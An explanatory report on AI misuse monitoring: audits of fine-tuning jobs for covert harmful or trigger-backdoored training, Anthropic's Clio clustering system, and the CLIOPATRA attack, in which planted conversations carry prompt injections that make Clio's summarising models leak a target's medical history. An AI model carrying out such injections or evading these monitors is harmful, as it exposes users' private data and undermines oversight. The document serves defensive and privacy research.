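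The adapted benchmark helps catch harmful models that standard tests can miss. Many of the harmful models looked fairly safe when asked ordinary harmful questions and misbehaved only when the prompt took a particular form. The training file helped the agent work out which form to try.

The researchers had the agent audit each of the eight attacks and five harmless jobs 20 separate times with each set of tools. That made 160 audits of harmful jobs and 100 of harmless ones per set. The table shows how many harmful jobs the agent detected at different false positive rates.

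| What the agent could use | No false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Questions to both models only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training file only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training file and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Training file, questions and adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All of these, plus file summaries and Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

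The main result is a 56.2% detection rate at a 1% false positive rate, but with only 100 audits of harmless jobs, 1% is a single false alarm. Raising the threshold enough to avoid it cuts the detection rate to 6.2%. The agent without summaries and Python drops only from 47.7% to 45.3%, so it may be the safer choice for a provider that can tolerate very few false alarms. Five harmless jobs are also too few to represent the range of work that real customers submit.

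The agent's detection rate also varied widely around the average. It detected each of the eight attacks at least once, but an attacker would presumably choose one of those it detected least often. Egler and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could still evade the agent frequently.

Some of the false alarms reflected real problems with the model. A model trained on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very useful. In such a case, the customer would have done nothing wrong, but the provider might still want to fix the model. Some jobs therefore don't fit well under either "harmful" or "harmless", and part of the false positive rate depends on how the researchers labeled them.

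An audit took several minutes. With only the training file and questions, the agent cost about $1 per audit, compared with an average of $120 for the fine-tuning job, and detected 20.3% of attacks. The additional tools cost more, but Egler and colleagues don't say how much. They also ran ten of the simple audits and gave the results to another agent, which investigated further before choosing the final score. This raised detection to 50.7% at the same false positive rate. The ten audits alone would cost about $10, less than a tenth of the price of the job.

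As with conversations, most flags would be wrong if attacks are rare. If 10 of 10,000 jobs were malicious, the agent, at its main reported rates, would flag five or six of those 10 and about 100 harmless jobs. Investigating every flag would mean opening about 100 innocent customers' files.

### Checks that don't need the training file

Several studies from 2026 try to detect harmful training from the tuned model alone. One approach is to make the model describe what it has learned. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of versions of a model to have known behaviours, such as playing down fire risks. They then trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, that made each version report its own behaviour. The adapter can then be attached to a new model tuned from the same base.

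The researchers tested the adapter on nine models covertly trained to help with harmful requests. Another program turned each model's answers into five guesses about its hidden behaviour, and at least one guess was right in 57.8% of runs. This figure isn't comparable to the auditing agent's 56.2%, because a correct guess among five is a different test from a single risk score, and the 57.8% comes without a false positive rate. In a separate test for deliberate underperformance, the adapter reported it in 33.0% of answers from models that did it and 15.8% of answers from similar models that didn't.

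Other methods examine the model's internals instead of its answers. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) ran the same 10 to 30 prompts through the original and tuned models and compared their activations, after filtering out changes linked to writing style. The method separated harmful from harmless training perfectly (AUC 1.000), even when only 1% of the examples were harmful. But the main experiments used a very small model (half a billion parameters) and one type of harm (bad medical advice). In a test across four models, with 5% of the examples harmful, the method reached an AUC of 0.95 or more on three.

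Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, compared the weights themselves, without running the model at all. They subtracted the original model's weights from the tuned model's to get the change that training had made, Δ*W*. They also trained reference models on purely harmful and purely harmless data, and averaged the changes in each group to get *H* and *N*. Their method, TRACE, then finds the non-negative numbers *a* and *b* that best fit

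Δ*W* ≈ *aH* + *bN*

harm score = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.6, the score is 0.25, which means only that the change in the weights resembles the harmless references more than the harmful ones. It doesn't mean that a quarter of the examples were harmful.

To check that TRACE wasn't just detecting harmful prompts, the researchers trained pairs of models on the same prompts, one to comply with the harmful ones and the other to refuse. TRACE separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.988. It also scored almost 1 on harmful data from sources that the reference models had not used. In the same four tests, CANARY scored only 0.66 to 0.73, far below Parekh's own results, so CANARY's accuracy seems to depend heavily on the models and data.

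TRACE did badly on a type of training that its references didn't cover. For models that misbehaved only in response to a secret trigger phrase, its AUC was 0.232, well below the 0.5 expected from chance, which means it usually rated the dangerous models as safer than the harmless ones. Adding references with such triggers raised the AUC to 0.721, but a provider can only add references for attacks it already knows about.

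Laboratory tests may make these checks look easier than they are. *Diff Mining* (2026) cites other researchers' argument that models trained on one narrow behaviour are unrealistically easy to detect. Real jobs mix many kinds of examples and change the model in many harmless ways. Bao and colleagues partly addressed this by training two of their models on 10,000 varied examples, a hundred times their usual number, and TRACE still ranked the resulting models by how much harmful training they had received.

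*Localize-and-Detect* (2026), which compares the outputs of the original and tuned models, has a related problem. Without information about the tasks the customer trained the model on, the method can't distinguish the normal vocabulary of those tasks from biased content that an attacker planted. A short description of the job's purpose might help a provider separate the two, and it would reveal much less than the training file.

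### What the checks expose about the customer

A training file can be more sensitive than a long chat history. OpenAI encourages customers to use realistic examples, including historical and logged data, and its *model optimization* presents training on "proprietary or sensitive data" as an advantage of fine-tuning. Microsoft gives the example of DraftWise, which makes software for lawyers and tuned OpenAI models on proprietary legal data. A hospital might upload thousands of doctors' notes. The patients would not have submitted those notes themselves and might not know that the AI provider has them.

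The provider has to store the training file at least until the job ends and process it in readable form. As with live exchanges, an automated scan therefore adds little exposure unless the provider saves or reviews what it flags. Medical and legal records are likely to cause false alarms because they describe injuries, drugs and crimes. Egler and colleagues' agent gave high risk scores to a harmless training set about proteins and disease because it misclassified the contents as false medical information.

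| Check | What it examines | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scan of the training file | Every record | Harm that no single example reveals |
| Standard test of the tuned model | Answers to the provider's own prompts | Behaviour that needs an unusual prompt |
| Comparison of weights or activations | The model's internal numbers | Types of training unlike the references |
| Auditing agent with the file | Records and both models' answers | Nearly half of the attacks in the 2025 study |
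| Monitoring after release | Conversations of the customer's users | Harm that looks innocent in each exchange |

Testing the model usually reveals less than reading the training file, but it can still expose confidential material. OpenAI warns that a model trained for too long may memorise its training data. Its answers to test prompts could then repeat parts of a record. A method that makes the model describe what it has learned might also reveal a business process the customer wanted to keep secret.

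Of the checks made before release, the auditing agent exposes the most private data. In the study, the program that summarised the training file had instructions to copy suspicious examples in full so that the agent could use them in its tests. A report on a hospital's job could therefore contain complete patient notes, and would need the same protection as the original file. The researchers also used an Anthropic model to audit jobs on OpenAI's platform. A provider that used a competitor's model to audit real customers' jobs would send their records to that competitor, unless it ran the model on its own machines.

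A provider that wanted to protect customers' privacy could arrange the checks so that each further look at the data needs a reason:

1. Before any customer data arrives, train the base model to keep its refusals during later fine-tuning. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) studies a defence of this kind, in which the provider never has access to the customer's file.
2. Scan the file automatically during the job, tell the customer which category failed, and save no copies of the examples.
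3. Test the tuned model with standard prompts and compare its weights with those of the original.
4. Let an auditing agent open the file if these checks raise a concern, and show a human reviewer only the excerpts that explain a high score.
5. Delete the file and the agent's notes once the review is over, and rely on monitoring of the model's use from then on.

Deciding when to move to the fourth step is difficult. In Egler and colleagues' study, the standard benchmark alone detected 19.4% of the attacks at a 1% false positive rate. If the agent opened a file only after a model failed that benchmark, it would never investigate about four fifths of the attacks. The provider would therefore also have to audit some jobs that had passed every earlier check, chosen at random or because the customer was new or the model especially capable. Customers should know about these audits before they upload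 anything.

Some customers may refuse any inspection of their files beyond what training requires. The provider would then have to rely on checking the model alone. An agent that could query both models but not open the file detected 1.4% of the attacks. Comparing weights looks far more promising, but Bao and colleagues tested it only on supervised fine-tuning of models with up to 32 billion parameters.

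## Clio: finding patterns of use without reading the conversations

Classifiers and probes detect types of misuse that their developers have already described. They are less useful against misuse nobody expected, or against a campaign spread over so many accounts that each conversation looks ordinary. Staff could find such patterns by reading a large sample of conversations, but this would greatly reduce users' privacy. Anthropic instead built Clio, in which AI models read the conversations and staff see only aggregate insights, which describe what many users do. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes the system, which Anthropic renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026.

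### From a conversation to a category

Marta Keller, an invented user, owns a bakery with 12 employees in a small town. One of her bakers is returning to work after cancer treatment, and she asks Claude to help her write a letter offering him shorter shifts. She mentions his name, his illness and the town.

Clio begins by extracting facets, which are attributes of the conversation. Ordinary code can extract simple ones, such as the number of messages. For facets that require interpretation, a model reads the transcript and answers a fixed question, such as what the user wants. In 2024 Clio used Claude 3 Haiku, a small and inexpensive model, for this step. The model was told to answer in at most two sentences and leave out names, places and other proper nouns. For Keller's conversation, it might write that the user wants to draft a letter offering an employee reduced hours after medical leave.

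Another program turns that sentence into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The k-means algorithm then sorts the lists into *k* groups, called clusters. It starts with *k* provisional centres, assigns each list to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its lists, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The aim is to make this total small:

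sum over all conversations of (distance from the embedding to its cluster's centre)²

If the data points are the numbers 1, 2, 9 and 10 and the centres start at 1 and 2, the first round puts 1 in one group and 2, 9 and 10 in the other. The centres then move to the groups' averages, 1 and 7. Now 2 is closer to the first centre, so the groups become {1, 2} and {9, 10}, and further rounds change nothing. Keller's request would end up near other requests about sick leave and returning to work. Tamkin and colleagues keep the real value of *k* secret because knowing it would help someone with many accounts work out how much activity could go unnoticed.

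A larger model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024) then names each cluster. It receives 50 random summaries from the cluster and 50 of the nearest ones from outside, so it can identify what distinguishes the cluster. Keller's cluster might be called "Draft workplace letters about leave and absence".

A run can produce thousands of clusters, so the model also sorts the clusters into broader categories, and those into broader ones still. The number of groups shrinks by the same factor at each level:

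factor = (number at the top / number at the bottom)^(1 / (levels − 1))

If a hierarchy has three levels, with 1,000 clusters at the bottom and 10 categories at the top, each level has one tenth as many groups as the level below it, so the middle level has 100 categories. Keller's letter might count towards "Write human resources documents" and, above that, "Assist with business communication". An analyst can browse these names on a map or a tree and see, for example, which languages are common in each cluster.

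Web and mobile app development was the largest category in one million conversations from October 2024, accounting for over 10% of them. Clio also found small clusters that few people would have thought to search for, such as dream interpretation and running Dungeons & Dragons games. Care for elderly people came up unusually often in Japanese and Chinese conversations.

### Four privacy layers and no formal guarantee

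Tamkin and colleagues count as private any information that could identify a person, a small group or a specific organisation. By that definition, Clio has to protect Keller's bakery as well as her baker. It has four layers of protection:

1. The model that summarises each conversation has instructions to omit private information.
2. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few different accounts.
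3. The model that describes each cluster also has instructions to omit private information.
4. An automated auditor, another prompted model, checks the finished descriptions, and Clio removes any cluster whose description contains private information.

If the first model included the name of Keller's town, the second would probably leave it out because it appeared in only one summary. If the second included it too, the auditor should remove the cluster. But the three model-based layers all use Claude models with similar instructions, so an identifying detail that one fails to flag may also be missed by the others. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge this risk of correlated failures.

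The auditor also scores a description only on whether it could identify someone, however sensitive the subject is. One example in its instructions describes a user's severe suicidal thoughts and gets the best possible privacy score because it contains no identifying detail.

None of this formally guarantees privacy. Differential privacy (DP) would put a mathematical limit on how much one person's conversation could change what Anthropic publishes. Under k-anonymity, each person in a dataset would look the same as at least *k* − 1 others (this *k* is unrelated to the number of clusters). Tamkin and colleagues argue that both are difficult to apply to Clio's "rich textual descriptions", and they rely instead on several layers of protection and on testing. Other researchers have since attacked those layers and proposed a formal alternative.

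### What the tests measured

To test accuracy, the team had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics in 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered them, then assigned each cluster to one of 20 known categories. It put 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing, and its accuracy was above 92% in every language. On a separate set of conversations about harmful subjects, which matter most for monitoring, accuracy fell to 84%. The team thinks this was partly because Claude was evasive about such subjects, both when it wrote the test conversations and when it sorted them. Conversations written to fit a topic are also probably easier to sort than real ones, which change subject.

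Checking Clio's summaries of real conversations required human reviewers, who compared 200 conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The inaccurate ones usually left out some of the user's requests from a long conversation. In a separate check of 5,904 cluster assignments, about 3% of conversations didn't clearly belong in their cluster.

For the privacy test, the auditor scored text from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies no one) at three stages of a run on 5,000 conversations. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, which the team counts as private. After the summary step, about 1.5% scored that low. Almost all the cluster descriptions scored 5, and the rest scored 4.

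The last result is less conclusive than it sounds. At 100 conversations per cluster, the size the team assumes when estimating costs, 5,000 conversations produce only 50 clusters. If 1 cluster in 100 revealed something private, a test of 50 would find nothing about 60% of the time. The paper's list of samples gives 25,000 conversations for this test, which would mean about 250 clusters and reduce that chance to 8%. The test also relied on Clio's own auditor to detect private information, so it couldn't reveal anything the auditor tends to overlook. The auditor correctly classified 98% of 1,237 deliberately difficult examples, but the private details in them were fictional ones that the team had inserted.

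Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81 at 2024 prices, assuming an average of 1,000 tokens per conversation. Of that, $45 was for the small model that processes the conversations. A person reading full-time at 240 words a minute would need about two and a half years to read the same text. Cost is therefore no longer much of a limit on how many conversations a provider can examine.

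### The version used for enforcement

Anthropic also uses Clio to find and ban people who break its rules, and for this it removes two of the four privacy layers. Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* calls this "a different version of Clio".

| | Research | Safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum number of accounts and conversations per cluster | Yes | No |
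| Automated privacy audit of descriptions | Yes | No |
| Results traceable to accounts | No | Yes |
| Who can see the results | Analysts, and the public if Anthropic publishes them | A small number of authorised staff |
| Whose conversations | Consumers' | Consumers' and some API customers' |

The change has practical reasons. Requiring a minimum number of accounts would hide a spam operation run from three accounts, and the audit would remove a description that named the company behind it. Anthropic also has to identify an account to ban it. But the assurance that no employee sees the conversations applies only to research. In safety work, authorised staff can trace a suspicious cluster to its accounts and read what the users wrote. Both versions exclude some accounts, including those of trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements.

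Clio found abuse that checking conversations one at a time would have missed. In one large cluster, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules, but together they revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam, and Anthropic removed the network. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the announcement published with the paper, dates this discovery to late September 2024. In another cluster, many accounts used an identical, complex prompt for sexually explicit role-play. Tamkin and colleagues also report that Clio exposed several accounts whose owners were reselling access to Claude without permission. Some of these operations varied their wording enough to evade a search for matching text, but Clio grouped them by meaning.

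Anthropic also ran Clio when it expected new kinds of misuse, for instance after it enabled Claude to operate a computer in October 2024. Before the 2024 US elections, a model picked out conversations related to US politics, and Clio clustered them. Staff reviewed the clusters, read a limited number of conversations and removed some accounts, mostly for producing campaign material. To find these accounts, Anthropic first had to separate out everyone in the sample who had discussed politics, including people asking how elections work.

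### Checking the other monitors

Anthropic also uses Clio to find out where its ordinary classifiers go wrong. The team had a model rate how concerning each of 500,000 conversations was, on a scale from 1 to 5. They then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so differences in the ratings account for about half (0.71 squared) of the variation in flag rates between clusters.

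The disagreements between the concern ratings and the classifiers are more useful than the correlation. In some clusters with low concern ratings, the classifiers flagged many harmless conversations. They misclassified job applicants' CVs as attempts to track people because CVs contain so many personal details. They also flagged questions about network security and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. Keller's letter contains personal details similar to those in a CV, so a classifier could plausibly flag it too.

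The classifiers also missed conversations that Clio rated as concerning. They often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. Claude may still have refused the requests in conversations the classifiers missed.

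Clio can help reduce false positives, which matter most when misuse is rare, by showing which groups of harmless users a classifier keeps flagging. But comparing the classifier's flags with the model's concern ratings treats those ratings as correct. On 200 conversations, the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human ratings, which is high, but the model and the classifiers could still make some of the same mistakes.

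### What forms no pattern

Clio's main weakness as a safety tool is that it only finds behaviour that recurs across many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues say it is no use for identifying a single case of extreme misuse, however serious the consequences.

Clio can miss a single dangerous request. Suppose one person asks for help making a nerve agent, and k-means puts the request in a cluster of 1,000 conversations about chemistry homework. The model that names the cluster reads 50 of the 1,000 summaries, so there is a 5% chance that it reads this one. Even then, its task is to describe what most of the group has in common. Dropping the minimum group size for safety work doesn't help, because the request never had a cluster of its own. A provider still needs a classifier or probe that scores each exchange.

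Tamkin and colleagues concede that an empty search result doesn't establish that a type of misuse is absent, and that a determined user could evade Clio. Clio also can't determine what a user intends, or connect requests that someone has split among different companies' models. Because of these limits and the errors in clustering, Anthropic did not ban accounts based on Clio's clusters alone. Staff investigated first, which protects users from wrongful bans but means that someone may read their conversations.

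### Outside researchers use the system

In 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups submit their own questions for analysis with the research version. They were the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each study covered about 250,000 consumer conversations from April and May. Stanford and Oxford studied the Claude chatbot, and METR studied Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. None of the researchers saw a raw conversation. Anthropic ran their questions on its own servers and gave them cluster descriptions and counts.

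The Stanford study, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), has the most detailed results. It examined how much was at stake in the work people brought to Claude, and counted a task as consequential if, for example, it affected outsiders or was hard to undo. Among conversations with a task to assess, 56% were rated consequential or higher. Anthropic summarised this as over half of Claude conversations, but about a third of conversations had no task to assess, so the share of all conversations is nearer 37%.

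Users directed the work in 72% of conversations. Conversations about high-stakes tasks averaged 12.4 turns, compared with 6.5 for trivial ones, and users in them were less likely to accept the answer unchanged. Shao and colleagues found friction, such as a misunderstanding or a wrong answer, in 49.7% of all conversations, and in most of those the user tried to correct the problem.

The Oxford and METR results were still preliminary in August 2026. The Oxford group found that users tended to be more positive in conversations where Claude was warm, and to push back where it refused or disagreed. These patterns don't show whether Claude influenced users or users influenced Claude. METR's results suggest that newer models save programmers more time. The analysis relies on Claude's guesses about how long tasks would have taken without AI, though the guesses correlated with developers' actual times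 in an earlier study.

The privacy protection makes such results hard to check. If a badly worded question leads the model to sort conversations wrongly, researchers can't read a few of them to find out. The groups therefore tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Shao and colleagues compared the model's answers with their own on ten WildChat conversations per question. The answers matched 56% of the time at first, and the team rewrote the questions until they matched on every sampled conversation. This is weak evidence that the model would sort new conversations correctly, because the sample was very small and the team had used it to rewrite the questions. Anthropic also found that some questions that worked on WildChat, which has more casual and creative conversations, produced misleading categories when applied to conversations with Claude.

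Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes how such errors arise. A model that has to find a problem in every conversation will find one, however small. The instructions for naming clusters also favour clear descriptions of harm, so ordinary legal guidance can be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected the question's wording had produced misleading clusters. It also warns against using the 2024 accuracy figures to support judgements about emotions or Claude's behaviour, because the original tests covered only conversation topics.

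### What the privacy audit covered

Before publicly releasing the three datasets, Anthropic gave them to specialists at Imperial College London's AI Security and Privacy Lab and asked them to try to identify users. The specialists had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with more available on request. They were to act as a "motivated intruder", a standard from the UK's data protection regulator that assumes a competent outsider who uses any public source. They could also use everything Anthropic had published about the method.

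The specialists identified no one, but one cluster description was worded distinctively enough for them to link it to a popular open-source software project. Anthropic didn't count this as a privacy violation because the specialists couldn't link use of the project to any identifiable person, small group or organisation. Anthropic still plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially.

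This is better evidence than the 2024 test, because people outside the company were looking for leaks. But they examined only what Anthropic was about to publish, after its staff had reviewed every cluster by hand. Their review did not cover Anthropic's own uses of the system, including the safety version, or the security of its servers. Anthropic also considered an attacker who plants conversations to push a target's conversation into a small, revealing cluster. It judged this possible but impractical, since the attacker wouldn't know when conversations would be sampled or what the researchers would ask.

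In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues listed the lack of any analysis by geography among Clio's protections against misuse, but the Stanford data later sorted conversations into 153 countries. A country is a large group, but combining it with a rare language or topic can leave a much smaller one. The minimum group sizes therefore have to apply to these combinations as well, and Anthropic says they do.

### Who decided what the researchers could see

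The agreements left the three groups free to publish findings inconvenient for Anthropic. The company could review their work only for accuracy, user privacy, its own confidential information, and information that would help people break its rules. It asked the groups to correct some of their descriptions of the method.

Anthropic had much more control over the data. It chose research groups it already knew, paid for the runs, checked the questions and decided which results to hand over. It altered or removed clusters that described how users got around its safeguards, and told the researchers why. These clusters covered 4.28% of the conversations in the Stanford study, 3.85% in Oxford's and 2.96% in METR's. *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, a commentary by the privacy software company Captain Compliance, concludes that the data environment was not independent, although the researchers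 were.

That criticism is fair, though some of the control is needed to protect privacy. Researchers who could read the conversations could check Anthropic's categories, but users would lose the assurance that no outsider sees their text. But an independent body could choose the partners and make the final decision on redactions without seeing any conversations.

Anthropic has since given METR much closer access for a different purpose. In October 2026, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that six METR employees would use the company's internal tools to assess its models and safety practices. They can publish without prior approval, but Anthropic can redact customer data.

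## Can summaries leak a user's secrets? An attack, and a mathematical guarantee

Clio's protections depend on models following instructions to leave out private details. But those models also read users' text, which can contain instructions too. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, used this weakness to make a copy of Clio reveal a chosen person's medical history. They argue that layers of instructions and filters can't reliably prevent such leaks, and that a mathematical guarantee is much more promising. Google has built Urania, a system with such a guarantee. Kairouz works at Google and co-wrote the papers on both the attack and Urania, so he has an interest in the comparison.

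### How the attack works

Suppose a 47-year-old man asks a chatbot about his breathing trouble and mentions that he has had lung cancer. An acquaintance knows his age, his gender and the breathing trouble, and wants to learn his medical history. The acquaintance can't see the conversation, but can open accounts, write other conversations and read the cluster descriptions that the provider publishes. Annamalai and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows which models Clio uses and how many conversations a cluster needs, and has a list of possible diseases that includes the right one.

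The attacker writes conversations about a person with the same age, gender and symptom, so that Clio is likely to group them with the man's. Each one also contains a prompt injection that gets the first model to pass the planted text on almost unchanged, and gets the model that describes the cluster to mention any medical history it finds there.

The attacker also exploits the minimum cluster size, a rule that should protect the man. If a cluster needs at least 50 conversations, the attacker plants 49. When the man's conversation joins them, the cluster reaches 50 and Clio publishes a description. Otherwise the cluster is usually too small, and Clio discards it. The attacker can therefore infer from a published description that the man's conversation is in the cluster.

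### What the researchers extracted

The researchers ran a local copy of Clio, not Anthropic's own system, on 1,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection of chatbot conversations. They then attacked 100 artificial medical conversations, one at a time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written these from synthetic patient records, and each mentioned the patient's age, gender, symptoms and medical history.

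After each run, the attacker searched the cluster descriptions for the target's known details and for the name of a disease. If the search failed, the attacker could guess or give no answer. A guess based only on age, gender and one symptom was right 22% of the time.

| Models used to run Clio | Right answers if the attacker always answers | Targets for which a cautious attacker answers | Cautious answers that are right |
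|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71% | 65% | 98.4% |
| Gemma | 37% | 19% | 100% |
| Llama | 37% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 34% | 17% | 100% |

The paper's main claim is that an attacker can extract the medical history from up to 65% of the target conversations with nearly 100% precision. That result is for the Qwen models. With the Claude models, for which Anthropic wrote Clio's prompts, the attacker succeeds on 17% of the target conversations. Precision there was perfect, but it was measured on only 17 answers. An attacker who was right 84% of the time would still get all 17 right about one time in twenty.

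The leak begins before the attacker's instructions affect the cluster description. Clio's first step left the disease in 49% of the Claude summaries and 73% of the Qwen summaries. A model told to remove identifying information may reasonably leave in an illness, because it isn't a name or an address.

The researchers separately tested Clio's automated auditor on 163 cluster descriptions from which the attacker had extracted the right disease. It flagged none of them as a privacy violation and gave more than half the best possible score. The auditor checks whether a description could identify someone, and "47 years old with breathing trouble" might fit thousands of men. But the attacker already knows who the man is and only needs to learn his disease.

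A second version of the attack disguised the stolen information as an ordinary research topic. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it worked on 25% of targets, compared with 26% for the undisguised version. A person checking the clusters before publication would probably find nothing odd in the disguised descriptions, though the researchers didn't test this with human reviewers.

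The attack becomes much less effective as the number of conversations grows, because the planted ones are less likely to end up in the target's cluster. With Claude models and five known symptoms, the cautious attacker extracted the disease for 26% of targets when there were 1,000 conversations, 8% when there were 10,000, and 2% (two of the 100 targets) when there were 100,000. Annamalai and colleagues argue that even a few cases are a serious breach, since a privacy system should protect every user, not just the average one.

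They also tried the method on requests for programming help. With Claude models, the attacker recovered a secret API key, a kind of password for software, from 56 of 100 conversations. These conversations were unusually easy targets because in each one the user asked the chatbot to reproduce the key exactly.

### Anthropic's reply and the unresolved question

Annamalai and colleagues reported the weakness to Anthropic. By their account, the company commented on the attack's feasibility and acknowledged the risk from such attacks. It was exploring better filtering at the summary and cluster stages and tighter limits on access to Clio. The researchers doubt that these measures will be enough, because filters miss things and an attacker can disguise the output further.

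Anthropic's 2026 audit, in which outside specialists failed to identify anyone in three datasets, is weak evidence against this attack. The specialists searched finished data, whereas this attacker plants conversations before the data exist. Anthropic considered planted conversations but thought an outsider would know too little about a study's timing and questions. Annamalai and colleagues answer that the outside research programme gives this knowledge to researchers and their acquaintances. Even these people would have to learn the sampling period before it ended.

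The two sides also disagree about scale. Annamalai and colleagues say Clio's privacy now depends mainly on how hard it is to submit a very large number of conversations, potentially millions. They cite Anthropic's own threat report as evidence that malicious actors routinely do this.

But writing more conversations doesn't make the target's conversation more likely to be sampled. Suppose Anthropic samples 1 conversation in 1,000. The attacker would have to write about 49,000 conversations to get 49 into the sample, and the target's conversation would still have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being included. Planting too many also backfires. If 1,000 planted conversations reached the target's cluster, the target's summary would probably not be among the 50 or so that Clio uses to describe the cluster.

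The risk to any particular Claude user therefore seems low. But most of the protection comes from random sampling and the size of the dataset, and little comes from the layers meant to remove private details. A provider that ran the same system on a small, complete set of conversations, such as one hospital's, would lose most of that protection.

The researchers believe that similar systems at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have related weaknesses, but they haven't attacked those systems. They concede that OpenAI's would be harder to exploit. Its classifiers choose from fixed labels, so an attacker has no free text to put a secret in.

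### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy (DP) limits how much one record can change what a system publishes. Let *D* be a set of conversations and *D′* the same set with one conversation added or removed. A randomised system *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible outputs *E*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) is in *E*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) is in *E*] + δ

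In other words, any result is at most e^ε times as likely with your conversation in the data as without it, apart from an allowance δ. The rule also applies with *D* and *D′* swapped. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The factor e^ε is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, 2.7 when ε is 1, and 148 when ε is 5. The allowance δ covers rare failures, and designers usually make it tiny, such as one in a million.

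The system needs randomness to satisfy this rule. Suppose a provider wants to publish the number of conversations about sick leave. The true number is 11 with the letter from Marta Keller, the bakery owner in the earlier example, and 10 without it. An exact count would reveal that her letter exists to anyone who knew about the other ten.

The provider can instead add a random whole number *k*, which can be negative, with a probability proportional to e^(−ε|*k*|). At ε = 1, the noise is 0 about 46% of the time, +1 about 17% and +2 about 6%. The published count is 12 with probability 17% if her letter is in the data and 6% if it isn't. Before rounding, the first probability is about 2.7 times the second, which is the most the rule allows.

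If δ is 0, the published result can multiply a reader's odds that Keller's letter was in the data by at most e^ε, whatever else the reader knows. This holds even if the reader has planted 49 conversations, because the rule covers every possible *D*, including one full of planted text.

### How Urania produces summaries

Tamkin and colleagues thought DP would be difficult to apply to Clio's rich descriptions. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, made it possible by restricting what the model that writes the descriptions gets to read. Their system has six steps:

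1. As in Clio, a model summarises each conversation, and another program turns the summary into a list of numbers.
2. A private version of k-means adds noise while it looks for cluster centres. It releases only the centres, so nobody outside the system learns which conversation belongs to which cluster.
3. Urania counts the conversations nearest to each centre, adds noise to the counts, and skips clusters whose noisy count is too low.
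4. A model picks up to five keywords for each conversation in a sample from the cluster. It has to choose them from a fixed list of about 200.
5. Urania counts how often each keyword occurs in the cluster, adds noise and keeps the most frequent ones.
6. A language model writes the cluster's name and description from those keywords alone.

Keller's letter might add one to the counts for "employment" and "medical leave", if those are on the list. Her baker's name can't leak, because the list doesn't contain it. The developers also have to build the list safely, either from public conversations or by using a method that satisfies DP on users' conversations.

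This design limits what a prompt injection can do. An injection can change which keywords the model picks for one conversation, but the model that writes the description receives no conversation text. Since a conversation can change up to five counts, the noise in the fifth step has to be about five times as large as it would be if a conversation could change only one.

### Why the privacy costs add up

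Each step that uses the conversations reveals a little about them. Suppose the clustering step has a privacy cost of ε₁ and the keyword step a cost of ε₂, with δ at 0. Keller's letter can make a given set of centres at most e^ε₁ times as likely. Once the centres are fixed, it can make a given set of keywords at most e^ε₂ times as likely. The probability of getting both is the product of the two, so the letter can change it by a factor of at most

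e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂)

The total privacy loss is therefore the sum of the separate losses, and any δ terms also add up. Counting keywords in thousands of clusters causes no more privacy loss than counting them in one, because each conversation belongs to a single cluster. Writing the descriptions adds no privacy loss, because the language model uses only keywords that already satisfy the guarantee.

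In Liu and colleagues' strictest test, clustering added 2 to the privacy loss, and the keyword counts, group sizes and keyword list added 1 each, for a total of 5. They call this setting "high privacy", although the guarantee still allows a factor of 148. Their loosest setting totals 17, which allows a factor of about 24 million.

### How much detail the noise destroys

Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified version of Clio on a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured how many of the topics in the non-private summaries also appeared in Urania's. They also had a language model choose which of two summaries described a conversation better.

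| Setting | Total ε | Topics covered | Comparisons in which the model preferred Urania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urania without noise | No limit | 91% | Not reported |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 72% | 62% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 46% | 65% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 27% | 69% |
| High privacy | 5 | 8% | 64% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the loosest setting to 300 at the strictest. Noise moves many cluster centres away from the conversations, leaving some with no conversations. Small topics are probably affected most, though the study didn't establish which topics disappeared.

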